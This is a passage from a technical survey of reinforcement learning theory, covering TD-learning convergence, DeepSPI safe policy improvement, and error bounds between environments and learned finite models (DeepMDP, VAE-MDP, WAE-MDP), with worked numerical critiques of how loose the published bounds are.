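*Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation* (Agazzi and Lu, 2019) obtains the same near-linear behaviour by multiplying the output of any smooth approximator by a large number α. The weights then need to move only about 1/α to change the output by 1, and over such a short distance the output is nearly linear in the weights. In this regime, called lazy training, on-policy TD learning converges even with approximators that would otherwise make it diverge. If the approximator has enough weights to fit every state separately, which requires a finite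 state space, TD learning converges to the true values. Otherwise it converges to a local solution whose error is at most (1 − λγ)/(1 − γ) times that of the best linear fit around the starting weights, plus a term that shrinks as α grows. These results cover only the evaluation of a fixed policy.

The main objection is that successful networks learn features, whereas a lazy network keeps the features it started with. A network that plays Atari games, for example, has to turn pixels into useful quantities. Agazzi and Lu acknowledge that lazy models have limited expressive power. They also analyse the mean-field regime, a different scaling in which the features of a very wide network change during training. Under technical assumptions, they prove that any point where learning stops in this regime is optimal, but they do not prove that learning reaches such a point.

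*Can Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Learn Representation?* (2020) proves that training a two-layer network in this regime converges, and that the features converge to the optimal ones. The most recent result, *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), does not require near-infinite width. It proves that a two-layer network of finite width learns useful features from its TD updates, even while its targets are still inaccurate. With d input coordinates, updating both layers produces a response to the relevant signal 2(d + 1) times as large as updating the output layer alone, or 22 times for d = 10.

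However, the proof covers only a family of MDPs constructed for the purpose. The observations lie on a sphere, the rewards and transitions depend on quadratic functions of the observation, and each time step has its own network. Actions have a limited effect because the probability density of the next state is always within 50% of uniform. The agent explores at random and then commits to a policy, and its average loss of reward per episode shrinks like d³H^(1/3)/T^(1/3) over T episodes of H steps. For d = 10 and H = 100, reducing this loss to 0.1 would take about 10¹⁴ episodes, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

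### DeepSPI: limiting how far the policy moves

Safe policy improvement (SPI) requires each new policy's return to be not much worse than the previous policy's. "Safe" does not mean that the policy avoids unsafe states. Classical SPI methods use tables and a fixed dataset that covers all states and actions. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) extends the idea to agents that keep collecting data while they train an encoder and a world model. The encoder maps states to a simpler latent space, and the world model predicts rewards and transitions in that space.

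In one example, an agent usually takes an action that leads to a steady reward of 1 per step. Another action leads to a region with negative rewards, but the agent takes it so rarely that errors there barely affect the model's average loss. The model wrongly predicts a reward of 20 in that region, so an agent that plans with it switches to the bad action.

In the other example, the start leads to state s₂ with probability 1 − ε and to s₃ with probability ε. The encoder gives both states the same representation, which does no harm as long as the agent takes its usual action. A second action gives a reward of 2 in s₂ but −2/ε in s₃. The agent tries this action rarely and may see only the reward of 2. If it then always takes the action, its expected reward is 2(1 − ε) − 2 = −2ε, ignoring discounting. To improve, it would first have to represent the two states differently, but its data don't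 show that it needs to.

Both failures involve a sudden change of policy. Delgrange and colleagues therefore restrict each new policy π' to a neighbourhood of the old policy π:

2 − C ≤ π'(a | s) / π(a | s) ≤ C for every state s and action a that π can take

with C between 1 and 2. Both policies must also allow the same actions. For C = 1.2, an action with probability 0.01 can rise to at most 0.012 in one update and needs 22 updates to reach 0.5. This gives the agent time to collect data on the consequences.

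Their convergence theorem concerns an agent that always picks the policy in this neighbourhood with the largest expected advantage. The advantage of an action is Q^π(s, a) − V^π(s), its gain over the current policy's average. This agent's value function never gets worse and converges to the optimum. The theorem holds only for finite state and action spaces. It also assumes exact advantages, an initial policy that gives every action a positive probability, and a sampling distribution that covers every state. It therefore does not prove that a network trained on samples converges.

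For more general, possibly continuous spaces, Delgrange and colleagues prove an error bound instead. Let L_R be the average error of the model's predicted rewards and L_P that of its predicted transitions, both measured on data from the old policy. If D is the largest ratio of new to old action probabilities, the new policy's return in the model differs from its return in the environment by at most

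N · (L_R/γ + K_V · L_P) / (1/D − γ)

N is the average episode length under the old policy, and K_V bounds how steeply values can change between nearby latent states. The environment must reset eventually, γ must be above 1/2, and D must be below 1/γ. At γ = 0.99 the ratio can therefore be at most about 1.01, and the rise from 0.01 to 0.5 takes around 390 updates.

The bound can be very loose. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, episodes last 100 steps on average, γ = 0.99, and D = 1.005. If the latent space is finite, the theory then gives K_V = 200. With both losses at 0.001, the bound is about 4,000, although no return can exceed 100. Both losses would have to be about 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ to bring the bound down to 1.

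A related theorem shows that if the encoder stays fixed during an update, the real gain in return is at least the gain the model predicts minus an error term of the same kind. Delgrange and colleagues also address the merged states by proving that small losses keep states with very different values apart in the latent space. This result holds with high probability over visited states, so rarely visited states can still be exceptions.

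The practical algorithm, DeepSPI, builds on proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used method whose objective removes the incentive to move the ratio of new to old action probabilities outside a set range. DeepSPI subtracts the model losses from the advantage inside this objective. DeepMDP, an earlier method, trains on similar losses separately, so changes to the encoder can move the policy out of the neighbourhood. But PPO's objective only discourages large changes and does not prevent them. Users also commonly set the range to allow ratios of 1.1 or 1.2, which are larger than the error bound permits at γ = 0.99.

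In a small maze modelled on the merged-state example, PPO gave the two critical cells the same representation and reached a return of about 4.8. DeepSPI separated them and reached about 8. Delgrange and colleagues also compared DeepSPI with PPO and with a PPO agent that used the DeepMDP losses on 57 Atari games. To make the games less predictable, they repeated the previous action 30% of the time and varied the starting positions. DeepSPI had better aggregate scores than both and lower transition losses. A variant that trained the policy entirely on trajectories imagined by the model learned in several games, but its median score was lower than those of the baselines. The experiments did not test whether the theoretical bounds were tight.

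### From convergence to safe reachability

None of these results bounds the probability of safe reachability for the policy obtained. They control other quantities:

| Result | What it controls | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Residual gradient and gradient TD | An average error for a fixed policy | The error at the starting states |
| Target networks with linear features | The distance to the projected Bellman solution | The distance from there to the true values, and an evaluation of the final policy |
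| Regularisation | The distance to a biased solution | The same, and a bound on the bias |
| Softmax exploration | The average size of the weights | A fixed final policy and an evaluation of it |
| Wide networks | The mean squared error over visited states | Usable constants, and the error at the starting states |
| DeepSPI, finite spaces | The discounted return in the limit | A bound for the policy at the time training stops |
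| DeepSPI, general spaces | The gap in return between model and environment | A suitable reward, and reliable upper bounds on the losses and constants |

A suitable reward is easy to add. With a single reward of 1 for reaching the goal safely, the discounted value is a lower bound on the probability of safe reachability. If an estimate V̂(s₀) of this value is off by at most e, it follows that

P_s₀(safe reachability) ≥ V̂(s₀) − e

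In the line example, a point that starts at 0.8 is at most 0.45, 0.275, 0.188 and 0.144 from zero after each of the next four steps. It therefore arrives within four steps, so the value at 0.8 is at least 0.99⁴ ≈ 0.96. With e = 0.02, an estimate of 0.96 would prove that the probability of arriving is at least 0.94. The true probability is 1, and the difference comes from discounting and estimation error.

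The hard part is establishing e. An average error is enough only if starting states make up a known share of the data. If every run on the line restarts after arrival, at least one in five visited states is a starting state. A mean squared error of 0.0001 over all visited states then implies a mean squared error of at most 0.0005 over starting states, and an average error of at most about 0.022. This would bound the success probability for a random starting state, but not for each one.

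With the same reward, DeepSPI's error bound also implies that the probability of safe reachability is at least the policy's return in the model minus the bound. To use this result, an engineer would have to compute that return, derive upper confidence limits for the losses from fresh data, and verify K_V and the ratio D for the actual networks. Delgrange and colleagues provide a version with confidence limits for fixed datasets. They suggest combining their world models with formal synthesis, which constructs policies that satisfy a specification, or with shields, which replace actions that they cannot show to be safe.

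## Error bounds between the environment and a learned finite model

The methods in the previous section change the learning algorithm so that its estimates converge. An engineer can instead train a policy with any deep RL method, run it to collect data and fit a finite MDP to the data. Existing software can then compute the probability of safe reachability in this MDP. The result is only useful with a bound on how far it can be from the true probability in the real environment.

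### From DeepMDP to finite models

*DeepMDP* (Gelada, Kumar and colleagues, 2019) proves bounds of this kind for agents that learn from images. Like DeepSPI, DeepMDP combines an encoder with a world model. If the model's largest error over all states and actions is small, its values are close to the real ones in every state. But no finite set of runs can reveal the largest error over a continuous space. The paper therefore also proves a version that uses the average error over the states a policy visits. An agent can estimate this average, but the resulting bound limits only the average gap between the model's values and the real ones.

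DeepMDP's latent space is continuous, so tools for finite MDPs cannot process it. Its bounds concern returns, not goals and dangers, and its experiments assumed deterministic transitions. Delgrange, Nowé and Pérez (2023), in *Wasserstein Auto-encoded MDPs*, add that it offered no verifiable measure of confidence. The same three researchers had addressed these points in their 2022 paper on distilling policies, which the first section introduced. There, Delgrange and colleagues made the following changes:

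- The latent model has finitely many states and actions.
- States carry labels such as "goal" and "unsafe", and the bounds cover discounted reachability and safe reachability as well as returns.
- The environment may be stochastic.
- The bounds on behavioural similarity need only the average error over visited states. Gelada and colleagues had proved such a bound for the largest error and speculated that a version for average errors was possible.
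- A formula gives the number of steps needed to estimate the errors with a stated confidence.

### Two maps and two losses

A state map φ assigns each real state s to a latent state φ(s), which one can picture as a cell. An action map ψ turns a latent action into a real one, and may depend on the real state. A latent policy selects a latent action using only φ(s), and ψ translates that action for the environment. The same latent policy can therefore run in both the environment and the model. The bounds apply to this policy and not to the original network, so the engineer has to deploy the latent policy.

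Let ξ be the long-run distribution of states and latent actions when the latent policy runs in the environment. The reward loss is the average error of the model's rewards R̄:

L_R = E_{(s,a)∼ξ} |R(s, a) − R̄(φ(s), a)|

The transition loss is the average error of its transition probabilities P̄:

L_P = E_{(s,a)∼ξ} d_TV(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a))

Here φP(· | s, a) is the distribution of the cell the real system enters next, and d_TV is the total variation distance. For example, if the real system enters cells A and B with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3, and the model assigns them probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, the distance is 0.1.

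Total variation penalizes a wrong prediction equally whether the predicted cell is next to the correct one or far away. DeepMDP mostly uses the Wasserstein distance, which penalizes near misses less. To use it, Gelada and colleagues have to assume that the distance between nearby latent states does not grow by a factor of 1/γ or more per step, which they call a relatively strong assumption. A finite model in which all distinct cells are at distance 1 satisfies this assumption automatically.

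### Bisimulation distance

Two states are bisimilar if they have the same labels and rewards, and if every action has the same probability of leading from either state into each group of bisimilar states. No experiment on their future behaviour can distinguish them. In a video game, two screens that differ only in the colour of an asteroid are bisimilar if colour has no effect on play.

This relation is all or nothing, so a tiny difference in one transition probability destroys it. The bisimulation distance grades it instead. For a fixed policy, and considering only labels, the distance is 1 if two states have different labels. Otherwise it satisfies

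d(s₁, s₂) = γ · W_d(P(· | s₁), P(· | s₂))

where W_d is the Wasserstein distance between the next-state distributions, measured with d itself. If two states behave identically until their labels differ for certain after 100 steps, their distance is 0.99¹⁰⁰ = 0.37 at γ = 0.99. The discounted probability of safe reachability never differs between two states by more than d.

If we treat the environment and the model as one large system, we can also measure the distance between a real state s and its latent state φ(s). Delgrange and colleagues prove that the average of d(s, φ(s)) over visited states is at most γL_P/(1 − γ). This bound covers every discounted property that the distance accounts for, so the engineer can check several properties on one model.

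### Deriving the reachability bound

The same bound for safe reachability alone has a short proof. Let V(s) be the discounted probability of safe reachability from s in the environment, and V̄(φ(s)) its counterpart in the model, both under the latent policy. Both are 1 in goal states and 0 in unsafe states, so there is no gap there if φ preserves the labels. Everywhere else, each value is γ times the expected value after one step:

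V(s) = γ · E_{s'}[V(s')] and V̄(φ(s)) = γ · E_{z'∼P̄}[V̄(z')]

where s' is the real next state and z' is the next cell drawn from the model. Adding and subtracting γ · E_{s'}[V̄(φ(s'))] splits the gap into two parts:

|V(s) − V̄(φ(s))| ≤ γ · E_{s'}|V(s') − V̄(φ(s'))| + γ · |E_{s'}[V̄(φ(s'))] − E_{z'∼P̄}[V̄(z')]|

The first part is the gap one step later. The second is the difference between the averages of V̄ under the real and modelled distributions of the next cell. Since V̄ lies between 0 and 1, this difference is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions.

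Now average both sides over ξ and call the average gap g. Because ξ is the long-run distribution, s' follows it whenever s does, so the first part averages to γg. The second averages to at most γL_P. This gives g ≤ γg + γL_P, and therefore

g ≤ γL_P / (1 − γ)

The proof for linear TD learning uses the same property of the long-run distribution.

For γ = 0.99, the factor γ/(1 − γ) is 99. Since no gap can exceed 1, the bound is informative only if L_P is below 1/99. The bound for returns is (L_R + γK_V L_P)/(1 − γ), where K_V limits the size of the model's values or the differences between them. With rewards between −1/2 and 1/2, K_V can be as large as 50 at γ = 0.99, and the bound then multiplies L_P by almost 5,000.

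### What the assumptions exclude

Delgrange and colleagues assume that the environment is ergodic, meaning that under any policy the system keeps returning to all parts of a single set of states, without a fixed period. This excludes a robot that can fall into a pit and stay there, and a system that can settle into one of several permanent modes. Without the assumption, the bounds hold only inside the set of states where the run ends up. In the line example, that set lies inside the goal set, so the bound would not cover any state outside the goal.

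Restarting episodes usually solves this problem, because the system keeps returning to the starting states. However, an episode that stops after a fixed number of steps is an MDP only if the state includes a step counter, which CartPole's four-number state lacks.

Restarting also changes the meaning of "eventually". In an ergodic system, a lander that succeeds in 1% of its episodes will eventually land with probability 1 if the episodes keep restarting. *Synthesis of Hierarchical Controllers Based on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (Delgrange, Avni et al., 2024) therefore suggests using the probability of reaching the goal before the reset, which amounts to adding the reset state to the unsafe set.

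The map φ must also preserve labels, so no cell may contain both goal and non-goal states, or both safe and unsafe ones. In the line example, the goal set ends at 0.15, so a grid with a cell from 0.1 to 0.2 would violate this condition. Delgrange and colleagues satisfy it by including the labels in the latent state. For this to work, the current state must determine the labels. If a danger can be detected only from the history of the run, memory must first be added to the state.

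The third assumption is that rewards lie between −1/2 and 1/2. Any bounded reward can be rescaled to fit this range, but converting back to the original units scales the errors too. If the original rewards range from −100 to 100, a reward loss of 0.01 corresponds to an average error of 2 points per step. Reachability values do not depend on this assumption because they come from labels.

### Estimating L_P without knowing the dynamics

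The definition of L_P contains the true distribution of the next cell for each visited state. To estimate that distribution directly, one would have to restart the system many times from exactly the same state. A simulator may allow this, but an ordinary run supplies one next state each time. Delgrange and colleagues estimate an upper bound instead. After T steps of the latent policy, they compute

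L̂_P = (1/T) · Σ_t [1 − P̄(φ(s_{t+1}) | φ(s_t), a_t)]

Each term is the probability that the model gave to cells other than the one the system entered. This equals the total variation distance between the model's distribution and one that puts all its weight on the observed cell. The average of these distances over the possible outcomes is at least the distance between the model's distribution and the true distribution over next cells, so the expected value of L̂_P is at least L_P.

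In a noisy environment, the estimate can be far too high. If the system enters one of two cells with equal probability and the model is correct, L_P is 0 but L̂_P is 0.5. The gap is smaller in the line example. Suppose the goal set |x| ≤ 0.15 is one cell and the point is somewhere in the cell from 0.25 to 0.35. The point enters the goal with a probability between 25% and 75%, depending on its exact position, and otherwise enters the cell from 0.15 to 0.25. If all positions in the cell are equally likely, a model built from frequencies uses 50% for both. Its true average error in this cell is 0.125, but the sampled estimate is again 0.5.

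A deterministic environment has no such difference. Only one next cell is possible for a given state and action, so the true distribution already puts all its weight on one cell, and

d_TV(φP(· | s, a), P̄(· | φ(s), a)) = 1 − P̄(φ(s') | φ(s), a)

The expected value of L̂_P is then L_P. Delgrange and colleagues expect L_P to often be lower in practice than its sampled upper bound, because the estimate is sensitive to randomness in the model. They illustrate this with a state that moves deterministically to a nearby state in the same cell. But L_P equals the upper bound in that case, so the bound does not overstate the loss. CartPole is deterministic apart from its starting state, so the estimation method cannot explain a high estimate there.

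### How many steps the estimate needs

To estimate both losses within ε, with probability at least 1 − δ, Delgrange and colleagues require

T ≥ log(4/δ) / (2ε²)

steps. For ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.005 this is 33,424. The number does not depend on the dimension of the state or the size of the model, because the run estimates only two averages. The model has to be fixed before the run starts, since a model fitted to the same data would look better than it is.

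At γ = 0.99, an error of 0.01 in the loss becomes an error of 0.99 in the reachability bound, so even a measured loss of 0 after 33,424 steps would leave a bound of 0.99. The 2024 paper by Delgrange and colleagues gives a formula for the error of the bound itself. Under this formula, reducing that error to 0.01 with the same δ takes about 265 million steps.

Both formulas come from Hoeffding's inequality, which bounds the probability that the average of independent bounded numbers is far from its expected value. Successive steps of a run are not independent, even when the run is long enough for each step to follow the long-run distribution. The 2022 proof nevertheless treats each step, in the limit, as an independent draw from that distribution.

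This can go wrong in a system with two modes. Suppose the system switches mode with a probability of one in a million per step, and the transition error is 0 in one mode and 0.5 in the other. The system is ergodic, and its long-run average error is 0.25. But a run of 33,424 steps has a 97% chance of staying in a single mode, which gives an average of 0 or 0.5. Either estimate is off by 0.25, although under the formula an estimate should be off by more than 0.01 in only 0.5% of cases.

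Fan, Jiang and Sun (2018), in *Hoeffding's Lemma for General Markov Chains and Its Applications to Statistical Learning*, provide the missing correction for a chain that starts in its long-run distribution. The number of steps grows by the factor

(1 + λ) / (1 − λ)

where λ measures how strongly successive states can depend on each other and is 0 for independent draws. For λ = 0.99 the factor is 199. Each term of L̂_P involves two successive states, so one has to apply the result separately to the odd and even steps, which doubles the number again. The 33,424 steps then become about 13 million. In the system with two modes, the factor is at least about a million before doubling.

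For deterministic dynamics, λ is typically 1, even with random restarts, so the correction gives no finite number. *Hoeffding's Inequality for Markov Chains under Generalized Concentrability Condition* (2023) weakens the requirements on how a chain must converge, but an engineer would still need to know how fast the unknown environment converges. It is simpler to use restarts and apply Hoeffding's inequality to whole episodes. If each episode starts from an independent draw and all episodes have the same length, the average loss in each episode is an independent number between 0 and 1. The engineer then needs 33,424 episodes, or about 17 million steps if each episode has 500.

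### A coarse grid with a large loss

A deterministic system that moves around a ring of cells shows how loose the reachability bound can be. The system spends exactly k steps in each cell. A model with one state per cell does not record how long the system has been in its current cell. If the model's transition probabilities match the observed frequencies, it leaves the cell with probability 1/k at every step.

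For k − 1 of the k steps, the real system stays and the model's error is 1/k. On the remaining step it leaves, and the error is 1 − 1/k. The average is

L_P = (1 − 1/k) · (1/k) + (1/k) · (1 − 1/k) = 2(1/k)(1 − 1/k)

For k = 5 this is 0.32, and the bound at γ = 0.99 is about 32 for a quantity that cannot exceed 1. The true gap is easy to calculate. From the cell just before the goal, the real value lies between 0.99ᵏ on entry and 0.99 on the last step, while the model has a single value for the whole cell:

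| Steps per cell, k | L_P | Bound on the average gap | Largest true gap in the cell before the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 49.5 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.32 | 31.7 | 0.04 |
| 20 | 0.095 | 9.4 | 0.16 |
| 200 | 0.010 | 0.99 | 0.66 |

From k = 2 onwards, the loss falls as the cells get larger, although the model gets worse. The system rarely leaves a large cell, so "stay" is nearly always the right prediction. The gaps in the last column are entirely due to timing, since without discounting the system and the model both reach the goal with probability 1 for every k.

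Even a useless model can have a lower loss. For k = 5, a model in which the state never leaves its current cell is wrong on one step in five, so its loss is 0.2, compared with 0.32 for the frequency model. However, its probability of reaching the goal from any other cell is 0.

L_P can also be the same for harmless and dangerous errors. Suppose a cell contains two equally common kinds of states, one leading to the goal at the next step and the other to the unsafe set. A frequency model gives each outcome a probability of 0.5, so its error is 0.5 in every state of the cell. The error is also 0.5 on the ring with k = 2, where the model's only mistake is a slightly wrong arrival time.

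### From an average to a single state

An engineer usually wants a bound for a particular starting state. If the state s makes up a share ξ(s) of all visits, its gap contributes ξ(s) times its size to the average, so

|V(s) − V̄(φ(s))| ≤ γL_P / ((1 − γ) · ξ(s))

A state that receives 1% of the visits has a bound 100 times the average bound. Delgrange and colleagues use the same step to bound the difference between two states in the same cell, with 1/ξ(s₁) + 1/ξ(s₂) as the factor. Gelada and colleagues have a similar result, but treat states as discrete to simplify the notation.

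In a continuous space, a single state usually has probability 0, so the bound is infinite. Dividing by the probability of a whole cell instead bounds only the average gap within the cell. Small losses therefore don't guarantee that all continuous states with the same representation behave similarly, although Delgrange et al. (2023) interpret the bound this way. For example, a cell may contain isolated points from which the system crashes, and if the policy reaches them with probability 0, they have no effect on L_P.

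A fixed initial state to which every episode returns is an exception, because a single point then has positive probability. The 2024 paper uses a special reset state from which the environment draws each new start. The share of visits to this state is 1/N, where N is the average episode length, and the bound becomes

|initial value in the environment − initial value in the model| ≤ N · L_P / (1 − γ)

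The earlier error bound for DeepSPI contains the same factor N. For N = 200 and γ = 0.99, the right-hand side is 20,000 · L_P, so L_P must be below 0.00005 for the bound to be informative.

The paper also gives a number of steps for estimating N from the run, but the proof wrongly replaces exp(−2Tε²η²) with exp(−2Tε²) · exp(η²), where η is an assumed lower limit on the reset frequency. Correcting this increases the number of steps by a factor of roughly 1/η², or 40,000 if η is 1/200. A known time limit makes the estimate unnecessary, because if no episode exceeds 200 steps, the average episode length can't exceed 200 either.

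The factor 1/(1 − γ) is avoidable when the question is whether the system reaches the goal before the reset. Imagine the environment and the model running side by side, with their random draws matched as closely as possible. At each step, they enter different cells with a probability equal to the total variation distance at the current state. The expected sum of these probabilities over an episode is N · L_P. Unless the two runs separate, both succeed or both fail, so

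|success probability in the environment − success probability in the model| ≤ N · L_P

This bound holds without discounting. For N = 200 and L_P = 0.0001, it limits the gap to 0.02, while the discounted bound is 2. It is still far too loose for the ring, where an episode that covers ten cells with k = 5 lasts about 50 steps and the bound is about 16.

If starting states vary, both results apply to the average over them, so the model can be completely wrong for 2% of starting states even when the gap is at most 0.02.

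## Training the finite model and checking the policy on it

The error bounds hold for any finite model, but they are informative only if its transition loss L_P is small. Delgrange and colleagues published a training method with the bounds in 2022 and replaced it with a faster one in 2023. Both methods start from a policy that already works and end by computing a probability of failure on the model.

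### From a trained policy to a finite model

Any deep RL method can supply the original policy. Delgrange and colleagues used DQN for tasks with a few separate actions and soft actor-critic (SAC), a method for continuous actions, for the others. The rest of the process is always the same:

1. Run the policy and store its transitions.
2. Train an encoder that turns each state into a string of bits. Some bits copy the labels, such as "goal" or "unsafe". A network produces the remaining bits by testing whether each of its outputs is above zero.
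3. Train networks that predict the reward and the next bit string.
4. Train a latent policy, which sees only the bits, to imitate the original policy. Researchers call this distillation.
5. Freeze all networks, run the latent policy in the environment and estimate L_R and L_P.
6. Compute the probability of failure, or of another property, on the finite model.

The method trains the networks of steps 2 to 4 together on a single objective. A sharp threshold at zero has no useful gradient, so training replaces it with a smooth S-shaped curve, and only the finished encoder uses the threshold. If the environment has continuous actions, the method also learns a small set of latent actions and the action map that turns them into real ones. For LunarLander, it learns three latent actions, which the map turns into throttle settings.

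Value iteration can perform the last step. It starts with all values at zero and repeatedly applies the previous section's equation for V̄, with failure in place of the goal. After k rounds the error is at most γᵏ, so 1,375 rounds reduce it to at most one in a million when γ = 0.99. Model checkers such as PRISM and Storm can check more complex properties of the same model. The amount of computation depends on the number of pairs of latent states, which is 268 million for a model with 16,384 states. Delgrange and colleagues cut their LunarLander model from 16 bits to 14 for this reason.

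Like the error bounds, the result applies only to the latent policy, not the original network. The original network takes the full state as input and may act differently in two states that have the same bits, so the finite model can't represent its behaviour.

### Collapse in the variational version

The 2022 method, VAE-MDP, builds on the variational autoencoder (VAE), which learns to compress data into a code and reconstruct the data from it. Training minimises the sum of two terms, distortion and rate. The distortion is high if the observed actions, rewards and next states are improbable given the latent states. The rate measures how badly the model predicts the code of the next state, using the average Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the code's distribution and the model's prediction of it.

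Training uses the rate in place of L_P because the rate is easier to minimise. The two are related by Pinsker's inequality, which states that the total variation distance is at most the square root of half the KL divergence. A rate of 0.02 therefore limits the average error on the same data to 0.1, but a limit of 0.0005 would require a rate of 0.0000005.

The encoder can make the rate zero by giving every state the same code, which the model always predicts correctly. This failure is called posterior collapse. On CartPole, Delgrange and colleagues found that a VAE-MDP without countermeasures mapped every state to a single latent state.

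The problem would show up in the return, because a policy that always receives the same state cannot balance a pole, but it would not show up in L_P. If the model never leaves its one latent state for safe positions and episodes last 200 steps, it is wrong about once per episode, so its L_P is about 0.005. That is far below the 0.40 of the CartPole model that Delgrange and colleagues later verified.

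The 2022 method prevents collapse in three ways. It slowly raises the rate's weight from 0 to 1. It adds a bonus for using many latent states and gradually lowers its weight from 10 to 0. It also samples stored transitions more often if their latent state has been rare so far. When Delgrange and colleagues sampled uniformly instead, the CartPole encoder ended up using only two latent states.

These remedies make training slow. On CartPole, the encoder first assigned codes almost at random, and useful learning began only after about 400,000 steps.

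### Optimal transport and dependent bits

The 2023 method, WAE-MDP, replaces the KL divergence with the Wasserstein distance. Computing this distance means finding the cheapest way to move probability from one distribution to the other, a problem known as optimal transport. The objective is to minimise

reconstruction error + L_R + β · (W + L_P)

where β is a weight chosen by the user. The reconstruction error is the distance between the real states and actions and those decoded from the latent ones. The two terms in brackets are the regularisers:

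- L_P, the transition regulariser, compares the code of the real next state with the model's prediction.
- W, the steady-state regulariser, compares two distributions of latent transitions. One comes from running the original policy in the environment, encoding its states and actions, and letting the model predict the next latent state. The other is the long-run behaviour of the model under the latent policy. Making them similar pushes the latent policy to act like the original one.

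W also prevents collapse. It compares distributions over all states together, so individual states can keep distinct codes. Delgrange and colleagues fix the target long-run distribution so that each non-label bit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, so an encoder that always outputs the same code is far from this target.

Neither Wasserstein distance has a simple formula, so an additional network is trained to estimate each one. The network learns a function with slope at most 1 whose average differs as much as possible between the two distributions. The largest such difference equals the distance. These networks receive 5 to 20 updates for every update of the model.

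During training, L_P uses data from the original policy, whereas the error bounds need data from the latent policy. The loss therefore has to be estimated again at the end, as in step 5 above.

WAE-MDP also corrects the way the model predicts bits. VAE-MDP predicts each bit independently, which can't represent even simple dynamics. Delgrange and colleagues illustrate this with a system of four states, where the first bit means "goal", the second means "unsafe" and the third distinguishes two unsafe states. From the start state 000, the correct probabilities of a 1 in the three bits are 1/2, 1/2 and 1/4. Treating the bits as independent gives:

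| Next state | True probability | Independent bits |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (goal) | 0.50 | 0.19 |
| 010 (unsafe) | 0.25 | 0.19 |
| 011 (unsafe) | 0.25 | 0.06 |
| 000 (start) | 0 | 0.19 |
| Codes that no real state has | 0 | 0.38 |

The total variation distance is 0.56, although each bit is correct on its own. A quarter of the probability falls on states that are both goal and unsafe. The WAE-MDP model predicts the bits in order, and each prediction depends on the bits before it, so the model can, for instance, give the second bit a probability of 0 once the first bit is 1. VAE-MDP needs a repair after training that replaces the learned transition probabilities with observed frequencies.

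### Results on five control tasks

Delgrange and colleagues tested WAE-MDP on CartPole, LunarLander and three other standard tasks. In MountainCar, a weak engine has to rock a car back and forth to get it up a hill. In Acrobot, the agent swings the tip of a two-part arm above a line. In Pendulum, it swings a rod upright and keeps it there. They trained five models per task and verified the one with the best balance of return and losses:

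| Task | Latent states | L_P | Meaning of failure | Discounted failure probability at γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 512 | 0.40 | The cart or pole leaves the safe range | 0.032 |
| MountainCar | 1,024 | 0.38 | The episode ends before the car reaches the goal | 0 |
| Acrobot | 8,192 | 0.65 | The episode ends before the tip reaches the goal | 0.002 |
| LunarLander | 16,384 | 0.13 | The episode ends without a safe landing | 0.070 |
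| Pendulum | 8,192 | 0.54 | The episode ends with the rod outside the safe angles | 0.035 |

The distilled policies matched the returns of the original policies and sometimes exceeded them. Delgrange and colleagues attribute the improvement to the encoder, which makes the policy act the same way in similar states. Distillation was up to 10 times faster than with VAE-MDP. Policies that are very sensitive to noise, such as those for simulated robots, remained hard to distil.

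The models are coarser than one would expect from their sizes. The CartPole model has nine bits, but three of them label unsafe position, unsafe angle and end of episode. The other six give at most 64 codes for safe states with four continuous coordinates, which corresponds to fewer than three intervals per coordinate.

The failure probabilities also look lower than they are, because discounting shrinks late failures. A CartPole policy that always failed at step 343 would have the same value of 0.032. The effect is stronger when failure means missing a goal, since the failure counts only once the episode is over. By default, an Acrobot episode that misses the goal runs for 500 steps, so a policy that always missed it would have a value of 0.99⁵⁰⁰ = 0.0066. The verified value of 0.0022 is a third of that, so the policy fails about one time in three if episodes end at the right time in the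 model.

### What the published losses prove

At γ = 0.99, the bound on the average gap between model and environment is 99 · L_P, and only a value below 1 is informative. For the published models it is:

| Task | Bound on the average gap | Factor by which L_P would have to fall for a bound of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| LunarLander | 13 | 260 |
| MountainCar | 38 | 760 |
| CartPole | 40 | 790 |
| Pendulum | 53 | 1,070 |
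| Acrobot | 64 | 1,290 |

The VAE-MDP models mostly had L_P losses between 0.2 and 0.6, which give bounds of 20 to 59. A bound of 0.05 requires an L_P of about 0.0005. Even checking a value that small to within 0.0001 would take 334 million independent samples at the confidence level Delgrange and colleagues used.

A smaller discount factor does not help much. The LunarLander bound falls below 1 only if γ is below 0.88, and the CartPole bound only if γ is below 0.71. At those values, a failure 20 steps away has a weight of 0.08 in LunarLander and 0.001 in CartPole. The undiscounted bound N · L_P is no better, at 26 for LunarLander if episodes last 200 steps on average.

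Delgrange and colleagues describe the bounds as "a confidence metric" that carries results from the model over to the environment, and write that reachability probabilities in the two are close. The published losses do not prove that these probabilities are close, but the models may still be good, because the bound can be far larger than the true gap.

Delgrange and colleagues also use the losses to compare models. This is more defensible, but a lower loss doesn't always mean a better model. The collapsed encoder is one example, and the ring of cells in the previous section is another, since the loss fell as the cells grew too large. So it makes sense that Delgrange and colleagues also consider the return when choosing a model.

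A direct comparison of returns is better evidence for the models. The discounted return computed on the model differed from the return measured in the environment by 0.04 for LunarLander and by 2.2 to 4.3 for the other tasks. With rewards scaled to between −1/2 and 1/2, the largest possible difference is 100, while the theoretical bound for CartPole can be as high as 2,000. The models predict returns much better than the bounds guarantee. However, failure probabilities may still differ a lot when returns are close, because the reward may hardly reflect the failure in question.

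For a single property, an engineer could count failures instead. The estimate of L_P uses 33,424 steps, enough for 167 episodes of 200 steps. If the latent policy completed all 167 without failing, and the episodes were independent, its failure probability would be below 1.8% with 95% confidence, which is far more informative than a bound of 40. But with a finite model, the engineer can also answer new questions without new runs and inspect how failures happen.

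The bound can be informative in the line example because episodes last at most four steps. If every cell had the average error of 0.125 that the previous section found for the cell from 0.25 to 0.35, the gap in success probability would be at most 4 · 0.125 = 0.5. The true gap is 0, since the point always moves inwards and reaches the goal with probability 1 in both the model and the environment. An engineer who doesn't know the dynamics would have to use the sampled estimate, which was 0.5 in that cell and would give a bound of 4 · 0.5 = 2.

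### Combining policies for separate rooms

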